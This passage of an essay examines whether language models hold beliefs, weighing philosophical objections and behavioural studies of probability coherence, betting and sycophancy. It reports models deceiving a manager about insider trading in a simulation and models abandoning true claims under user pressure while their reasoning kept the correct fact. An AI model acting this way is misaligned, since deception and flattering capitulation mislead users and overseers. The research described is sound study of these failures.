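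A sceptic could object that the network inside the system still receives only tokens. But Bob's brain has no direct contact with Burundi either. It receives signals from his eyes and ears, which give him contact with the world because they depend on what is out there. Shanahan's worry about the kennel concerns this kind of dependence, and researchers can investigate it by removing the dog from the picture and leaving the kennel.

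In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is very hard to establish, because a network that learns to predict what people write, and later what they will approve of, may well learn something about people. They add that the science of the mind is too young for anyone to say with confidence what kind of history or body a mind requires.

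The objection still partly applies to a chatbot without tools, which could not check a letter from the hotel. Tools have limits too, since a web search can return an error that one site copied from another, and a chatbot may not search even when it can. These limits mostly affect how reliable its beliefs could be. A recluse who gets all his news from one bad newspaper still has beliefs, even though he is badly informed.

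### Not caring about truth

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars pay attention to the truth so they can lead people away from it, while bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July speaker who talks at length about the Founding Fathers. The speaker wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history.

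Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They call text soft bullshit if it is produced without regard for its truth, and hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead people about its aims. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to write convincing text. They are less certain whether it has the intentions that hard bullshit requires. In their view, connecting ChatGPT to a database wouldn't solve the problem, because this would make accurate text more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

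Hicks, Humphries and Slater are mainly objecting to the word "hallucination", which suggests that a chatbot perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. But others could turn their point into an argument about belief:

1. Anyone who believes something cares whether it is true.
2. A language model doesn't care whether what it writes is true.
3. So a language model doesn't believe what it writes.

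A problem with this argument is that someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true can still have beliefs. Frankfurt's speaker has many beliefs about the Founding Fathers, and may believe everything he says. Similarly, an estate agent who describes every street as quiet may know which ones are noisy. Calling a chatbot's output bullshit is a stronger objection to the idea that it asserts things, because asserting something involves taking responsibility for it.

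The second premise is also less secure for a chatbot than for a model that only continues text. As Hofweber and colleagues argued, post-training can give a model's states the function of being true, although human raters sometimes reward flattery instead. A database can also make a chatbot more likely to be accurate without guaranteeing it, much as a ledger does for a clerk.

John Haugeland thought that understanding takes more than a regard for truth. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), he complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers "don't give a damn". To follow a story about a man who betrays his friend, a reader has to see why betrayal is shameful, and Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about its own life and character could see this. The programs he had in mind were very different from modern language models, since they worked from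 facts and rules that programmers had typed in, but a modern model doesn't obviously care about its own life and character either.

It isn't clear that belief requires this kind of caring. A person can believe that Malabo is a capital city without caring whether it is. Haugeland could answer that even a trivial belief counts as a belief only because the person who holds it cares about other things. Every human believer does care about something, but it is hard to tell whether belief requires this or whether it is just a fact about humans.

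Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "specificity problem" for the question of how detailed a theory of belief should be. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence goes against what they believe, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum include that discomfort in their theory of what a belief is. On such a theory, a system that calmly gave up every refuted claim might have no beliefs, however sensibly it reasoned. Shevlin suggests that the right level of detail depends on what one wants to explain. The light-sensitive cells in vertebrate eyes respond to light differently from those of many insects and molluscs. A theory of vertebrate vision should include this detail, but a theory of animal vision should leave it out. Similarly, discomfort may belong in a theory of human belief but not in a theory of belief in general.

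In *Truth and Rule-Following* (1998), Haugeland set a requirement that is easier to test. He thought that thinkers must hold their findings to standards and reject any result those standards rule out. An accountant whose books don't balance, for example, looks for the error. A chatbot that contradicts itself about a receipt and lets both answers stand fails this requirement, whether or not it feels anything.

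In *Deciding to Believe* (1970), Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information about its surroundings, draws conclusions and prints them out. The machine can be wrong but never insincere, because its messages express its internal states directly. Williams denied that such states would be beliefs.

1. A believer must be able to keep a belief to itself, or say something else instead.
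2. Williams's machine can do neither.
3. So Williams's machine has no beliefs.

The first premise is plausible for creatures that speak, since believing something is supposed to be different from deciding to say it. It needs some adjustment for dogs, which can't assert anything. But chatbots don't closely resemble Williams's machine. A user can ask one to play a murder suspect who conceals where he spent the night, and it can keep concealing this through many questions, then reveal it when the game ends. One might object that this isn't insincerity, because the user asked for it.

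Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn described a harder case in 2023. They had GPT-4 act as a stock trader in a simulation, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. It often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade, although its private working notes mentioned the tip and nobody had told it to lie. A sceptic may be right that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story about a crooked trader, but its report to the manager did not simply repeat its notes, so Williams's reason for denying beliefs to his machine doesn't carry over to a model like this one.

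### Playing characters

The crooked trader suggests another objection. If a model plays characters, then perhaps "I believe" is only a line in a part.

1. When a language model writes "I believe", it is writing the words of a character.
2. The character is fictional, so its beliefs are fictional too.
3. There is nobody behind the character who could hold the belief instead.
4. So nobody holds it.

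Shanahan did much to develop the idea of role play, though he offered it mainly as a safe way to talk about chatbots. He says people can describe a chatbot as having beliefs and desires, much as they describe a character in a play, without taking the description literally. He adds that a chatbot may play a whole distribution of characters at once.

He illustrated this in 2023, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, using the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer the same questions without having settled on an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. So if it names a pencil, it would be a mistake to say it had believed all along that the object was a pencil.

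But a model sometimes settles on something in advance. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude ended the line with "rabbit", and researchers found that a feature for "rabbit", a pattern of internal activity that stands for the word, was already active before it began the line. So the twenty questions example shows only that a model can talk as if it had made up its mind when it hasn't.

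Shevlin objects to the third premise. Ordinary role play involves a player with real intentions and beliefs. An actor who plays a furious man isn't furious, but he really intends to look furious, and he knows where the door is. Shevlin considers whether a chatbot could be more like the Surrealists' game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or text after seeing only a scrap of what came before, so the result can be striking although nobody intended it. He thinks this comparison suits base models, which drift between voices, better than assistants, which keep to one character while taking in new information and acting on it. For a chatbot to play a good bookkeeper, something has to add up the receipts it is given, because no script contains their total.

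He still finds role play useful for explaining why Claudius talked about a blazer. But he worries that, in practice, users find it hard to keep thinking of companion apps as fiction, because the makers design the apps to use emotional language and build relationships with users.

If something does the believing, we still have to say what it is. Chalmers starts with the modest claim that the systems people talk to have quasi-beliefs, meaning that their behaviour makes sense if we suppose they have beliefs, whether or not they really do. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. That seems right, but we can first ask what has the quasi-beliefs.

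Chalmers looks for something that does the talking, lasts through the conversation, is fairly coherent, has the attitudes it appears to have, and forms a unified system. The trained model in the abstract doesn't fit, because it never changes and it behaves very differently in different settings. A piece of hardware doesn't fit either, because a data centre in New York may process one reply and another in Texas the next, and a single chip may serve many conversations at once.

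That leaves the instance, but a product can switch models halfway through a conversation. For example, the office worker may ask a harder question, which the software passes to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers says she is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread, while Beckmann and Butlin say she is now talking to something else.

Their reason is that a different model can't use the numbers the first one has stored. For each token, a model stores lists of numbers, called keys and values, which later steps draw on through attention. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A new model has to read the transcript from the start and build its own keys and values. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might lose the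 plan to end the line with "rabbit" and end it with "habit" instead.

Beckmann and Butlin also use this against Jonathan Birch, who holds that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and who calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion". The 64,000 channels may be a weaker reply than they look because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same stored numbers from the transcript. Products do this routinely when they move a conversation to another server. Birch could say that the transcript and the weights therefore fix everything that matters. Beckmann and Butlin can answer that a belief may be real while it lasts even if somebody could reconstruct it from records.

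Beckmann and Butlin also propose two ways to count characters as minds. A mind might be a stretch of one conversation in which a single character persists, or it might be the machinery in a model that produces that character in any conversation. On the second proposal, the helpful assistant who reads the expense claims and the one who reads the colleague's own version of events are one mind, which could believe both that the receipts are false and that they are genuine. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no worse than a person believing different things at different times, since each branch of the mind has had different information.

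Some of their evidence suggests that a character can be more than the words in a transcript, because what a model says about itself depends partly on internal states that the words don't show. They had the model Qwen 3 32B hold a conversation that drew it into a persona that claims to be conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times. They then altered the numbers that the model had stored during its earlier replies, left the transcript unchanged, and asked again. It called itself a language model all ten times. They note that this was a small test on one model.

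They distinguish deep characters like this from parts that a model plays on request. In work they cite by Sturgeon and colleagues, models that convincingly played historical figures mostly kept their internal markers of what is true, roughly as an actor playing Darwin still knows what year it is. Training that turned models broadly malicious changed those markers more widely. A model playing Darwin therefore seems to have something separate from the part, while a deeper character may be hard to distinguish from the model playing it. Neither result fits the idea that a model only produces lines that nobody believes, but neither shows which entity is the believer.

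### Against belief, or only against conviction

Shevlin's own proposal, the minimal cognitive agents framework, helps to sort these objections. He suggests that belief varies by degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other states in reasoning, and how much emotion it carries. Human beliefs already vary in this way. People may hold political views for decades and feel anguish at giving them up, but revise a belief about where they left their glasses without distress. In Capgras delusion, a patient is strongly convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative but often doesn't reason about who arranged it or why.

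A chess program's "beliefs" respond to the board and combine with one another, but they are only about chess. A language model's belief-like states cover almost anything people write about, and Shevlin thinks they can combine to produce new conclusions. He therefore expects them to have more in common with human beliefs than a chess program's states do.

Objections about evidence and reasoning count against belief itself, because if a chatbot ignores evidence and contradicts itself, there is little left for the word "belief" to describe. A lack of contact with the world and repeated blunders on one topic also count against belief. All of these problems depend on the system and the subject, so they can't show that no language model believes anything. Williams's argument would also count against belief, but it applies only to a machine that can't say anything other than what its states dictate.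 Similarly, role play counts against belief only if there is nobody behind the role.

Haugeland's complaint that computers don't care and Miller's point that a model has nothing to lose both count against a model having convictions. So does the short life of an instance, since the one that accused a colleague on Monday may no longer exist on Tuesday to defend the accusation. But a temporary bookkeeper on her last day at a firm can believe that two receipts are false, even if she doesn't care about the firm and won't be there later to explain why.

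## Behavioural tests: does one belief explain many answers?

The office worker could ask the chatbot how likely the 3 March receipt is to be false, whether she should leave it out of the total, and whether it would bet that the hotel has no record of the stay. A person with a view about the receipt would base all three answers on it. If the chatbot's answers are unrelated, there is little reason to say that it has a view.

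Economists have studied people this way for decades. A commenter on Jessica's post cites John Rust's 1987 paper about Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace bus engines. Rust tried to work out Zurcher's rule from his decisions. According to the commenter, Rust didn't need to talk to Zurcher or even know that he was human.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) similarly turns the interpretationist account of belief into something measurable in language models. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, that one number should predict its answers to many differently worded questions about the case.

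### The model in symbols

Take a patient who may have chronic kidney disease, and let z be the language model's degree of belief that he has it. Nobody can observe z, so Smolin and Wilder infer it from the answers. For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient, they assume that

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

Here a = 1 means the model answers yes, and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number α sets the model's baseline tendency to say yes to this question, and β sets how strongly its answer depends on z.

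Written in odds, the formula raises the odds of z to the power β and multiplies the result by a constant, e^α, to give the odds of a yes. Suppose the constant is 4 and β is 2. If z is 0.6, its odds are 1.5, so the odds of a yes are 4 × 1.5² = 9, a probability of 0.9. If z is 0.2, its odds are 0.25, and the probability of a yes is 0.2. Yes and no are equally likely when z is 1/3.

When prompted for a probability, the model may give different numbers on different runs. Smolin and Wilder assume that these numbers scatter around z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale. Without this assumption, z could be any score that rises as the model becomes more suspicious.

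Without restrictions like these, finding a z that fits would mean nothing, because a single number can store any behaviour. Suppose a model answers thirteen yes-or-no questions at random, and we write its answers as a string of ones and zeros with a decimal point in front. This number "predicts" every answer if the rule for each question is to read the digit in the matching position. But under that rule, the fifth answer flips back and forth thousands of times as the number rises from 0 to 1.

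This can't happen under Smolin and Wilder's formula. Since β is positive, a higher z must make a yes more likely on every question, and each question has only one tipping point. A model that is more likely to screen Ann than Bob, but more likely to bet that Bob is ill than that Ann is, doesn't fit the formula, whatever z values the two patients have. α and β also vary by question, not by patient, so the researchers can't adjust them to fix a bad prediction about Bob.

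The restrictions come from decision theory, partly by way of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder also worked on. Yamin, Tang and colleagues add that what an agent wants may depend on its action and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the patient's other details. Otherwise one could explain any decision by saying that the agent liked making it for that patient, without referring to the agent's beliefs.

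### One choice in three wordings

One of the patients is a 70-year-old man who reports no high blood pressure and no diabetes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model's z for him is 0.4. Smolin and Wilder's prompts include these three:

- Screen him if the probability that he has the disease is at least 33.3%.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 2 points if he has it and loses 1 point if he doesn't.
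- Decide whether to screen him, given that missing a real case costs twice as much as a false alarm.

The answer to all three should be yes. The probability of 0.4 is above the threshold. The bet gains 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. Not screening has an expected loss of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, against 0.6 for screening. If z were 0.3 instead, all three answers should be no.

In general, if a right yes gains r points and a wrong yes loses 1, saying yes pays on average when r·z > 1 − z. This gives a threshold of

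t = 1 / (r + 1)

The researchers used r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. The equivalence holds for someone who cares only about the average number of points, but a cautious person might decline the bet at z = 0.4 and still recommend the screening.

Changing the stakes but not the patient also helps interpretationists separate beliefs from desires, because the prompt supplies the stakes and whatever stays constant across prompts is a better candidate for a belief. The same arithmetic could separate the two halves of the chatbot's advice about the expense claims. If wrongly accusing a colleague is nine times as bad as letting a false claim through, reporting her makes sense only above a probability of 0.9. A chatbot with a z of 0.75 could say without contradiction that the receipt is probably false and that the office worker should not report anyone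 yet.

### How well one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder asked each of nine models 16 questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One domain was kidney screening, with patient data from a US national health survey. Another was Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, the models read descriptions of social science experiments and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

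Three of the questions asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other thirteen asked for decisions. One was a plain choice, and the rest were split equally among threshold, betting and cost wordings. The researchers fitted the formula on some of the cases and held back others for testing. On the held-back cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers to predict the thirteen decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the likelihood answers.

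They scored the predictions partly by concordance, which is how often a prediction correctly orders two cases that the model answered differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for the strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in those models' answers (R²). Scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general capability.

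A formula with separate values for each question might merely capture habits specific to those questions. The researchers also fitted a version that shared α and β across wordings, then tested it on a wording left out of the fitting and on a whole domain left out of the fitting. For example, they could fit it to thresholds and costs in kidney screening and Werewolf, then predict bets about social science experiments. For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.8. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the original formula's predictions. One number seems to capture most of what a strong model's answers have in common.

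Asking for that number directly also worked well. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, measured as concordance above chance. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give at least 0.86. Nobody has tried this with expense receipts, but the result suggests that the office worker would learn a good deal by asking a strong model, "How likely is it that this one is false?"

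In weaker models, the stated number was a poorer guide, and the wording of a choice mattered more. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to say yes to the equivalent threshold question. Smolin and Wilder found that these framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model they tested for them. The effects suggest that a weaker model may still have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. Similarly, a cook can reliably turn down the hotter of two pans without being good at guessing temperatures in degrees.

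### Different instances, different degrees of belief

So far z has described the model as a whole, but each answer came from a particular instance. To test how much the conversation affects the answers, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. From each piece of reasoning, they then ran five separate continuations that asked for a probability. With 30 cases, this produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

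On average, the shared reasoning explained about half the variation among answers about the same case. Given identical evidence about a Werewolf player in two conversations, a model could reach different levels of suspicion because it had reasoned differently. Answers given after one line of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same one. This fits the idea that a belief about a particular case belongs partly to the weights and partly to the instance. The finding covers only two models, and half the variation could be a small amount if the answers barely vary.

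It is also compatible with the results on repeated questions in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026). Frontier models rarely contradicted themselves on questions chosen so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could explain a contradiction, but models fine-tuned on a narrow task often did. A model can put the risk at 40% in one conversation and 55% in another without flatly contradicting itself.

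### Decisions that carry more information than the stated belief

Other researchers have found a lot of incoherence. Yamin and colleagues studied the question closest to Smolin and Wilder's. They used four diagnosis tasks and four model set-ups: GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, they asked the model for the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

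If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has, its decision should reveal nothing more about who is ill. A model might give each of a hundred patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them. If those patients are ill more often than the rest, the decisions must have drawn on information that the stated 20% left out.

This happened in all 16 combinations of task and model, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Adding the decision to the stated probability cut the error in predicting the true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. Decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. This was clear in nine of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever clearly went against it.

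These results don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's. The stated probability is one measurement of z, and it misses some information, especially in weaker models. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from all 16 answers, they too found that the decisions contained some information z didn't capture, though little in highly capable models.

### Bets against one's own estimate

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap between confidence and action. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each model's probability for an event, then showed it the market's odds and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a 40% chance when the market gives it 45% should bet against it.

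No model bet in line with its own estimate more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this for the stronger models, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models worked out the best bets on a fair coin without error.

This is harder to reconcile with Smolin and Wilder's results, but several differences between the studies matter. Pal and colleagues' models are older than GPT-5.6 Terra. They also saw the market's odds only when they came to bet, and a sensible forecaster might revise an estimate after learning what other people think. If a model moves from 40% to 46% after seeing a market price of 45%, it should now bet on the event. Comparing that bet with the original estimate makes the model look inconsistent when it may only have revised its estimate.

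The two studies would also score some behaviour differently. Suppose a model accepts a bet only when the probability of winning is at least 50%, although it should accept at 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder's formula can account for this quirk through α and β, because the model remains predictable. Pal and colleagues would count many of its choices as inconsistent with its beliefs. The first score is useful for forecasting a model's behaviour, and the second for checking whether the model applies a rule it was given.

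Pal and colleagues' models were fairly consistent from one betting task to another. When the researchers changed the goal from maximising average winnings to a more cautious one, the direction of each model's bets correlated at around 85 to 90%. Something steady was guiding the bets, even though the stated estimate didn't match it. (The same researchers tested whether models defend confident answers when users object, which is a question about pressure.)

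### Updating on new evidence

A model could answer every question from a single degree of belief and still handle new evidence badly. Probability theory has an exact standard for this, Bayes' theorem. Let D be the claim that a patient has diabetes, X what the model already knows about her, and E some new measurements. The probability of D after learning E should be

P(D | X, E) = P(E | D, X) · P(D | X) / [P(E | D, X) · P(D | X) + P(E | not D, X) · (1 − P(D | X))]

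Pal and colleagues gave models part of a patient's record and obtained a probability of diabetes, then revealed the rest and obtained a second probability. They also had the models estimate how likely the new measurements were with and without diabetes. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and estimates those two likelihoods as 0.6 and 0.2. These estimates imply an updated probability of 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56. If the model gives 0.90 instead, the squared difference between the two updated probabilities is about 0.11.

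The average squared gap was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a gap of about 24 percentage points, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models, equivalent to about 33 to 50 points. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less well after seeing the full record than before.

The method may exaggerate the models' inconsistency. The models had to answer with a single letter, T or F, and the researchers took the probability of T as the degree of belief. A model that assigns diabetes a 70% probability, but always gives the more likely answer, would put nearly all its probability on T. The measurement would then reflect the model's choice of answer rather than its confidence. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor ways of extracting confidence may cause some of the inconsistencies.

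In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods came close to Bayes' theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on later tasks.

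Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the models' probability estimates are wrong. If a model badly misjudges how common high blood sugar is in healthy people, applying Bayes' theorem exactly will carry that error into its answer, while a cruder rule may avoid it. In Pal and colleagues' diabetes test, by contrast, the answer calculated with Bayes' theorem predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own second answer for every model except GPT-4o. So a departure from Bayes' theorem doesn't by itself show whether a model is reasoning worse.

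Whether a model reasons before it answers also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models from several families and release years failed to update accurately when they answered without reasoning first. Smolin and Wilder's prompts all asked for reasoning before the answer, which probably helped their models to be consistent.

None of this contradicts the claim that one number explains many answers, because Smolin and Wilder did not test how z changes as evidence comes in. A doctor may overreact to every blood test and still act sensibly on whatever she currently believes. Her colleagues could predict her prescriptions from her latest estimate, even though she reached it by a flawed process.

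### Breaking the rules of probability

Other tests check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that the models of the time often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Since most people make such errors and still have beliefs, the errors alone don't show that a model has none.

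Yamin and colleagues tested one of these rules alongside their decision tests. The overall probability of a condition should equal the average of its probabilities in different groups, weighted by group size. If a quarter of feverish babies have jaundice, and a model puts the risk of some illness at 30% with jaundice and 10% without, its overall figure should be 15%. The models' errors were usually larger than those of a statistical program trained on the true rates. The models that did best on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, which is good evidence that the two kinds of coherence are separate.

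*From Prompts to Posteriors* found that probabilities from different conversations frequently broke the rules of probability, while those a stronger model gave within one dialogue were mostly coherent. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests an explanation. If a model's reasoning in one conversation leads to a 60% chance that a receipt is false, and its reasoning in another leads to a 55% chance that it is genuine, the total is 115%, though neither conversation contains a contradiction. It is not yet known how much of the measured incoherence arises this way.

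### What a sceptic can accept

Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. Whether a receipt is false is such a fact, but it is unclear what one number could represent when the question is why the colleague submitted it. Real conversations also last longer, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models can update in a roughly Bayesian way early on but get worse at it over extended interactions.

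Passing such a test also doesn't prove that the model's report is sincere. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as closer to failing to refute a reported belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sophisticated model that misreported its estimate and chose its actions to match would also pass.

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. A spreadsheet that calculates kidney risk and applies a threshold would be more consistent than any language model, yet hardly anyone would say that it believes the patient is ill. One reply is that the spreadsheet works in only one domain, whereas the same strong models were predictable in all three. For an interpretationist, that breadth is a good reason to treat the models and the spreadsheet differently. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will see the models only as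 more versatile than the spreadsheet, and further success at predicting their answers is unlikely to change that person's mind.

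## Behavioural tests: does a model keep its answer under pressure?

The chatbot calls the 3 March receipt false. The office worker replies, "No, it's fine," and the chatbot agrees that it's fine. Whether this reversal suggests that the chatbot never had a belief depends on how strong her reply was as evidence that the receipt was fine.

Her saying that the receipt is fine is some evidence that it is, because people say this more often about genuine receipts than false ones. Suppose the chatbot's degree of belief that the receipt is false starts at 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. Suppose also that people in her position are four times as likely to say "it's fine" about a genuine receipt as about a false one. Bayes' theorem then divides the odds by four, which lowers the degree of belief to about 0.43, so the chatbot would be right to change its answer. But if she repeats herself more forcefully,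 she adds almost no information, since she would probably insist whether or not the receipt was genuine. A believer should therefore adjust its degree of belief after her first remark, adjust it much more after a letter from the hotel, and hardly adjust it after the tenth repetition.

Counting changed answers doesn't show whether a model gave in to pressure or corrected a mistake. *FIGS* (2026) criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for treating every switch between a right and a wrong answer after a challenge as a fault, even when a valid objection leads the model to correct itself.

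### Five claims that ought to be safe

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested five claims that few people would ever give up: the Earth is round, people landed on the Moon, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They call a belief core if dropping it would force changes throughout a person's other beliefs. They admit that fewer beliefs depend on the claim about Madrid than on arithmetic.

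Each conversation opened with a false claim, for example that Barcelona is the capital. Once the model had rejected it, the researchers applied four kinds of pressure:

- They told the model that it only repeats its training data and so can't know anything.
- They asked it to trust the user as a friend or partner.
- They seized on small admissions, such as "I can't verify this myself", and demanded that the model apply them to the claim in question.
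- They stopped discussing the claim and criticised how the model argued, for instance by accusing it of always finding a graceful way to avoid committing itself.

None of this is evidence about Spain or the Moon. A model gave way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

All eight models from October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave way to appeals to friendship and trust, typically within three to eight turns. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some rejected these appeals, pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning and let the conversation stall. The researchers then argued that a model that can't validate its own reasoning has no grounds for rejecting any particular claim. When that failed, they attacked the model's style of arguing. Every model eventually gave way. One DeepSeek model wrote,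 "There is nothing left to hide behind. Just you and me," and declared that the Earth is flat.

This is good evidence that such conversations exist, but not that they are common. The researchers ran each conversation five times and recorded a failure if the model gave way in any run. A model that gave way in one run in ten would fail about 41% of these five-run tests, since 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped once the model gave way or always continued for 20 turns.

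Suspending judgement is also much less serious than endorsing a falsehood. A philosophy student may concede in a seminar that she can't be certain she has hands, and still act as though she has them.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* concluded that all current models "fall short of human-level cognition". The later version claims only that the models failed to protect these five claims under these conditions, which is about as much as the experiment supports. The experiment included no ordinary beliefs for comparison, so it can't show whether models protect arithmetic better than a bus timetable. I find it more telling that no model that gave way took the obvious alternative of keeping the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

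### How training can reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the evidence. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy increased with model size and with training on human feedback. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it across the commercial assistants of the time and traced it partly to human judgements that reward agreement. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another early experiment, in which simply asking "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

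To train on human rankings, developers build a second model, called the reward model, to predict which of two replies a rater will prefer. They then tune the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that if raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the reward model learns to reward agreement itself.

The standard mathematics shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit. If training reaches its ideal result, the odds of an agreeable reply against a correcting one become

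new odds = old odds × exp((r_agree − r_correct) / β)

where r is the reward for each reply, and a smaller β lets training move the model further from its original behaviour. In an invented example, raters choose the agreeable reply 60% of the time, which gives a reward difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds by about 7.6. A model that used to agree with the user's mistake 20% of the time would now do so about 65% of the time. Real training is messier, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the reward, the tuning procedure or their interaction causes the increase.

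### Twenty-five turns of pressure

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in longer conversations. A language model played a user who was confidently wrong and wrote a new objection after each reply, for up to 25 turns. Half of the opening questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The study counted a model as having collapsed if it stated the assumption in its own voice as a general truth.

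| Model | False fact: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotype: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions where the model never stated the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 both played the user and judged the replies, although a human checker agreed with 88% of a sample of its verdicts. Longer pressure doesn't always work better. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which used questions about images, models' reasoning gave way less under multi-turn pressure than under a single challenge on every dataset but one.

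Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers train them not to endorse them, but don't give them comparable training to defend facts about traffic lights. If so, a model's firmness on a topic may reflect its training more than how strongly it believes something.

Three of the four models in the table sometimes show their reasoning. When these models gave in and accepted a false claim, their reasoning still contained the correct fact 50% to 83% of the time. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply didn't contain one.

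Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found something similar in Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run with or without a separate reasoning stage. With reasoning on, about half of its first wrong answers on multiple-choice questions came after reasoning that had reached the right answer, compared with 11% to 15% with reasoning off. They conclude that reasoning creates the mismatch.

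However, on one question set, reasoning cut the share of questions on which the model gave way from 30% to 12%. This means the mismatches rose only from about 4% of all questions to 6%, while the other failures fell from about 26% to 6%. Reasoning seems mainly to have kept the model from giving way.

### Moving for evidence, moving for insistence

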